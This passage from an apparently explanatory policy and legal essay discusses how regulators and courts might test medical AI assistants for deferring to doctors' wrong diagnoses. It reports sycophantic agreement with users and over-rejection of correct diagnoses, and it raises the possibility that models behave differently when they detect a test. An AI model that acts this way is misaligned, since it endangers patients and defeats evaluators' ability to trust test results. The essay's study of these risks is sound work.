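|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Resistance to over-reassurance, and escalating too little or too much | Close, because the tool reassured a doctor who should have worried |
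| Calibration | False confidence on contested or outdated information | Partial, because a tool can defer while sounding unsure |
| Gathering and analysing information | Incomplete lists of diagnoses and premature closure, which means settling on one too soon | Close, but only if the test messages include a wrong opinion |
| Communication | Automation bias, among other things | The reverse problem, in which the user defers to the tool |
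| Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, the order of the input and long conversations | An added opinion could be one more variation |

The other five are staying within scope, clinical knowledge, calculation, performance across groups of patients, and the conduct of software that takes actions. Scope testing includes emotional manipulation and drift over many messages, which resemble pressure from a user but concern what the tool will discuss. Innolitics' list does not include testing with a clinician's mistaken opinion. A vendor could follow the list carefully, use only neutral queries and never learn its tool's flip rate.

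Robustness testing could cover deference with little extra work, because it already calls for several versions of one question, and one of them could include a doctor's wrong diagnosis. But rewording a question should not change the tool's answer, while a doctor's opinion may deserve some weight, so the FDA would have to specify how much the opinion may change the answer.

The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which Innolitics lists five methods of increasing rigour:

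- Running the device on past patients' data.
- Shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a real clinic but nobody sees its answers.
- Conversations with actors who play patients.
- Review of real cases by clinicians.
- A prospective study.

Testing a tool for doctors would require actors to play mistaken doctors. Lopez and colleagues simulated something close to this with written lists. The FDA also tentatively suggests a panel of clinicians, or a "median clinician in practice", as the standard for open-ended answers. That might be a weak standard for deference, since ordinary clinicians also sometimes give way to confident colleagues.

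### Testing before sale or after

The most disputed question in the FDA's discussion paper is whether the agency should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring once it is on sale. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real answers and watching for drift. MedTech Dive reports that the manufacturer would be responsible for the monitoring, though clinicians, hospitals and insurers might have a role.

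Innolitics strongly favours trading studies before sale for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of a model and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, whereas monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Innolitics is paid to help get such products cleared, but its argument is good for problems that appear only in use, such as how a particular clinic's doctors respond to warnings.

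The case for relying on monitoring after sale instead of testing before it is much weaker for deference. A vendor can measure the flip rate before sale without involving patients, at a small cost compared with a clinical study. Ordinary monitoring would probably miss the problem. The family doctor had no reason to report the tool's answer, because it looked right, and the cancer came to light 14 months later. A clinician who reviews a sample of answers sees a reasoned paragraph that agrees with a colleague, and can't tell whether the tool would have answered a neutral query differently. Monitoring would detect deference only if the software also ran the neutral query in the background.

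In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on the FDA Law Blog, Lenz (2026) doubts that the trade will happen. The FDA has said before that evidence gathered after sale can fill gaps in what a maker knew beforehand, but in the firm's experience the agency's device centre has been reluctant to act on this. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit within existing procedures, but some of the monitoring may need new legal powers. The FDA expressly leaves open the question of its authority, and says the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

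Formal policy may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance years after that. In the meantime, it made policy through individual decisions. In 2020 it accepted the first predetermined change control plans, which let a maker agree future updates with the FDA in advance, before Congress had authorised them. A requirement to test for deference could begin the same way, with a reviewer asking one company for a flip rate.

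### What the commenters want

RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to guide how much evidence a device needs, but objects to using them as a new classification system. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around categories instead of reducing risk. Device law already creates that incentive, since a vendor can avoid regulation by leaving image analysis out of its product.

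The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks suggests a general, human-like ability. It wants tests of specific tasks, including "responding appropriately as new information emerges", which is very nearly the definition of justified updating. A task-based test of an assistant that doctors use to check diagnoses would have to include some wrong diagnoses, so the Chamber's approach could test for deference better than a broad examination of medical knowledge would.

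Doctors' groups mostly argue about who should test the tools. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider organisations want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This is plainly right for deference, since a single doctor sees one answer per patient, while the maker can run thousands of paired cases. The AMA asks for oversight in proportion to risk. Hospitals asked for much the same in response to an earlier FDA request, and 24x7, a trade magazine, reports that they said they lacked the resources to monitor the tools themselves.

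The clearest request for a rule about sycophancy came before the discussion paper. Stanford HAI's *Response to FDA's Request for Comment on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), writing about chatbots that people use for mental health, recommended designs that prevent sycophancy, a trusted outside evaluator, and a duty on developers to give testers direct access to the same models that users get. Such access would be useful for testing clinical tools too, because an outsider who can reach a product only through its website can't easily run 54,300 queries.

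Some lawyers think the whole approach may exceed the FDA's powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. States license doctors, and the FDA has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine. A test for deference raises less of a problem than a general examination, since it checks only whether a product does what its maker sells it to do.

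### Software outside device law

None of this applies to the family doctor's tool if it is non-device CDS. Covington notes that the discussion paper does not settle which generative tools are devices, and the Chamber wants the FDA to decide that before it applies any risk framework. Many tools may fall outside the device rules. Goodman and Morgan (2026) wrote in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* that the January guidance had relaxed key device requirements, affecting many generative tools that suggest diagnoses.

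The FDA could still bring exempt software back under device law if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely. A high flip rate for suspected cancers would be good evidence for that finding. But the agency can't use device law to make the vendor of a non-device produce that evidence, so it would depend on outside researchers.

Regulators could also use the federal certification of electronic health records. Since January 2025, developers of certified record systems that supply predictive decision support have had to give users a list of facts about how its makers built and tested it. A flip rate would fit easily on that list. However, the rule requires only disclosure, so a developer could comply while reporting a terrible score. It also does not cover a tool that a clinic buys separately and opens in a browser. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the list from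 the certification rules as part of a wider effort to deregulate.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has a broader reach. A company needs a reasonable basis for what it claims about a product, and for health claims that usually means scientific evidence. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, though it scored 53% in a test. A vendor that advertises its tool as an independent second opinion, but has never checked whether the tool's answer depends on the clinician's, could face a similar case. This gives vendors a reason to test even if no rule requires it, but only if they make such a claim.

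State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and in September 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a rate of severe errors below one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates any accuracy figure it advertises. Under similar terms, a vendor that advertised 90% accuracy based only on neutral queries would have to disclose that limitation.

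In December 2025 a bipartisan group of attorneys general from dozens of states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test models for such outputs before release, let outsiders evaluate the models, and publish the results. The letter creates no legal duty, and the harms it describes mostly involve children and vulnerable adults talking to consumer chatbots. But its signatories can sue, and they have put the leading model developers on notice. A clinical vendor that builds on one of those models would find it hard to claim that nobody had raised the issue.

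A state legislature could simply require the test, since the federal preemption clause covers only devices.

### The FTC's proposed statement on altered outputs

State laws of this kind face a different federal obstacle. Executive Order 14365 directed the FTC to address how its ban on deception might conflict with state laws that make developers alter otherwise accurate outputs. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement in response. Under the proposal, as Stanford Law School describes it, a developer can deceive consumers by steering a model towards objectives the user did not ask for without telling the user. The statement mainly targets state AI laws, particularly liability rules that the FTC believes push developers to change outputs for fear of being sued.

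A vendor might therefore argue that a state limit on flip rates would force it to alter its answers. The argument is weak in the running case. The tool's unprompted answer, a colonoscopy, was right, and a limit on deference would protect it from a change that the doctor never requested. The family doctor asked whether the diagnosis was correct, and presumably did not want a tool that simply agrees with its user.

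The Stanford post applies the statement to sycophancy. It argues that if training a model to keep people engaged makes it agree with them, the developer is steering the output towards something the user did not ask for. The post presents this as its author's inference, since the statement mentions neither sycophancy nor engagement, and a case would still need a misleading claim or omission that mattered to a reasonable customer. The argument also fits poorly with deference that nobody intended and that the model picked up from ordinary text.

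The vendor's argument would be stronger against a badly written law. If a state required software to dispute every diagnosis a doctor proposed, the tool would have to make inaccurate objections to correct diagnoses. A rule that scores needless objections as well as flips avoids this problem.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union can require the test more directly. The independent body that assesses a tool before sale can ask for evidence that the tool performs as intended in doctors' ordinary use. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the Commission can also adopt common specifications where existing technical standards are inadequate. It could adopt one for diagnostic assistants that sets out the paired test and a limit on deference, even before the AI Act's postponed duties apply.

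Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, also treats diagnostic software as a device. Its older classification rules let the makers of much of this software certify it themselves, and the agency has long planned to tighten them. Since 2024 it has run the AI Airlock programme, in which companies try out AI devices under its supervision, and a test for deference could start there. The National Health Service in England expects makers of health software to keep a log of known hazards and what they have done about each. Deference belongs in that log, and a hospital could decline to buy a tool whose maker had left it out.

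### Whether the results would mean anything

A test that regulators publish can end up in the text that developers use to train their models. The FDA acknowledges this contamination as a weakness of public benchmarks, according to Innolitics. It would make a tool's flip rate misleadingly low, because a model that has memorised the answer to a case is less likely to change it when a doctor suggests another. The usual remedy is to keep the test cases secret. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could maintain such datasets and run parts of the assessment. Secrecy makes a failing score harder for the vendor to challenge, so an evaluator would at least have to show the vendor some retired cases.

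Updates are a more practical problem. If the vendor rents its model from another company, that company may change it without notice, and last month's flip rate may no longer apply. The FDA asks how makers should detect such changes. Innolitics proposes rerunning tests every night. This is affordable for deference tests, but a tool with a steady 1% flip rate would fail the 59-case test on nearly half of all nights. A vendor could instead watch the trend over a larger set of cases. It could also fix the model's version in its contract so that it can test a new one before doctors see it.

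Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document on the model's safety testing, that the model's responses sometimes included suspicions that it was being tested. Those tests examined the model's conduct, not medical advice, and such suspicions do not establish that the model behaved differently as a result. But a tidy case history followed by an obviously wrong opinion is easy to recognise as a test, so a model might reject the opinion during a test and accept it in a real consultation.

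The best answer is to test on real messages. With suitable protection for patients' privacy, an evaluator can take a sample of doctors' messages, remove their opinions and put the rest to the same version of the tool. The original answers came from real use, so they could not have been affected by the tool detecting a test. If the tool recommended a colonoscopy far more often without the opinions, its good performance on invented cases would be weak evidence that it does not defer to doctors. As with a background query, it would be difficult to separate the doctors' guesses from their findings.

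The most likely unwanted result of a rule is over-correction. A vendor facing a 5% limit on flips could train its tool to stick to its first answer, like the version of GPT-5 that rejected most wrong diagnoses but also most correct ones. The FDA's elements already count excessive escalation and excessive refusal as failures. A rule on deference should limit the rates of both, as well as the rate of flips. A vendor that could not meet all three limits would have to publish its results and let hospitals choose.

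### What a pass or a fail would count for in court

The effect of a test result on a lawsuit depends on whether the law required the test. Under the Restatement, a product that violates an applicable safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses. If a state set a 5% limit on deference and the family doctor's tool had a rate of 20%, the 58-year-old would no longer need to argue about risks and benefits, but would still have to prove causation.

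Passing the test would help a vendor in court less than failing it would hurt. A jury can consider compliance but still find a defect. Regulations usually set a minimum, and a tool that meets it can still fail some patients. In the invented 10,000 consultations, a neutral query would have caught 700 of the doctors' mistakes. A tool with a flip rate of just under 5% would miss nearly 35 of those, and any of the patients affected could sue. Their cases would be harder to win than before, because the vendor could show that it had measured the problem and reduced the number of misses from 400.

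A test is also stronger evidence the more closely it matches the injury. A passing score averaged over all of medicine is poor evidence of how the tool handles bleeding with anaemia, and a pass by a model that the vendor replaced before the consultation is no evidence about its successor. A rerun of the doctor's own message would usually persuade a jury more than either. If the tool keeps its recommendation in all 20 runs with the doctor's opinion included, the general score hardly matters, and the claimant will struggle to show that the opinion caused the wrong answer.

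A vendor that voluntarily tests its tool, fails, and sells it anyway creates close to the worst possible evidence against itself. Doing so shows that the vendor knew of the danger, and in many states it could support punitive damages, which punish the defendant beyond compensating the claimant. A vendor that first ran the test after the 58-year-old's diagnosis might not be able to keep the result from the jury. Federal evidence rules exclude later safety improvements as proof of an earlier defect, but many courts treat a later test as an investigation rather than an improvement and let the jury hear it.

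A legal requirement would remove a vendor's reason not to measure its tool's flip rate, and hospitals could use the results to compare tools. If the tool is a regulated device, a vendor that met a specific federal limit might also argue that federal law preempts a patient's state-law claim. The rule could therefore make the tool safer but weaken patients' claims.
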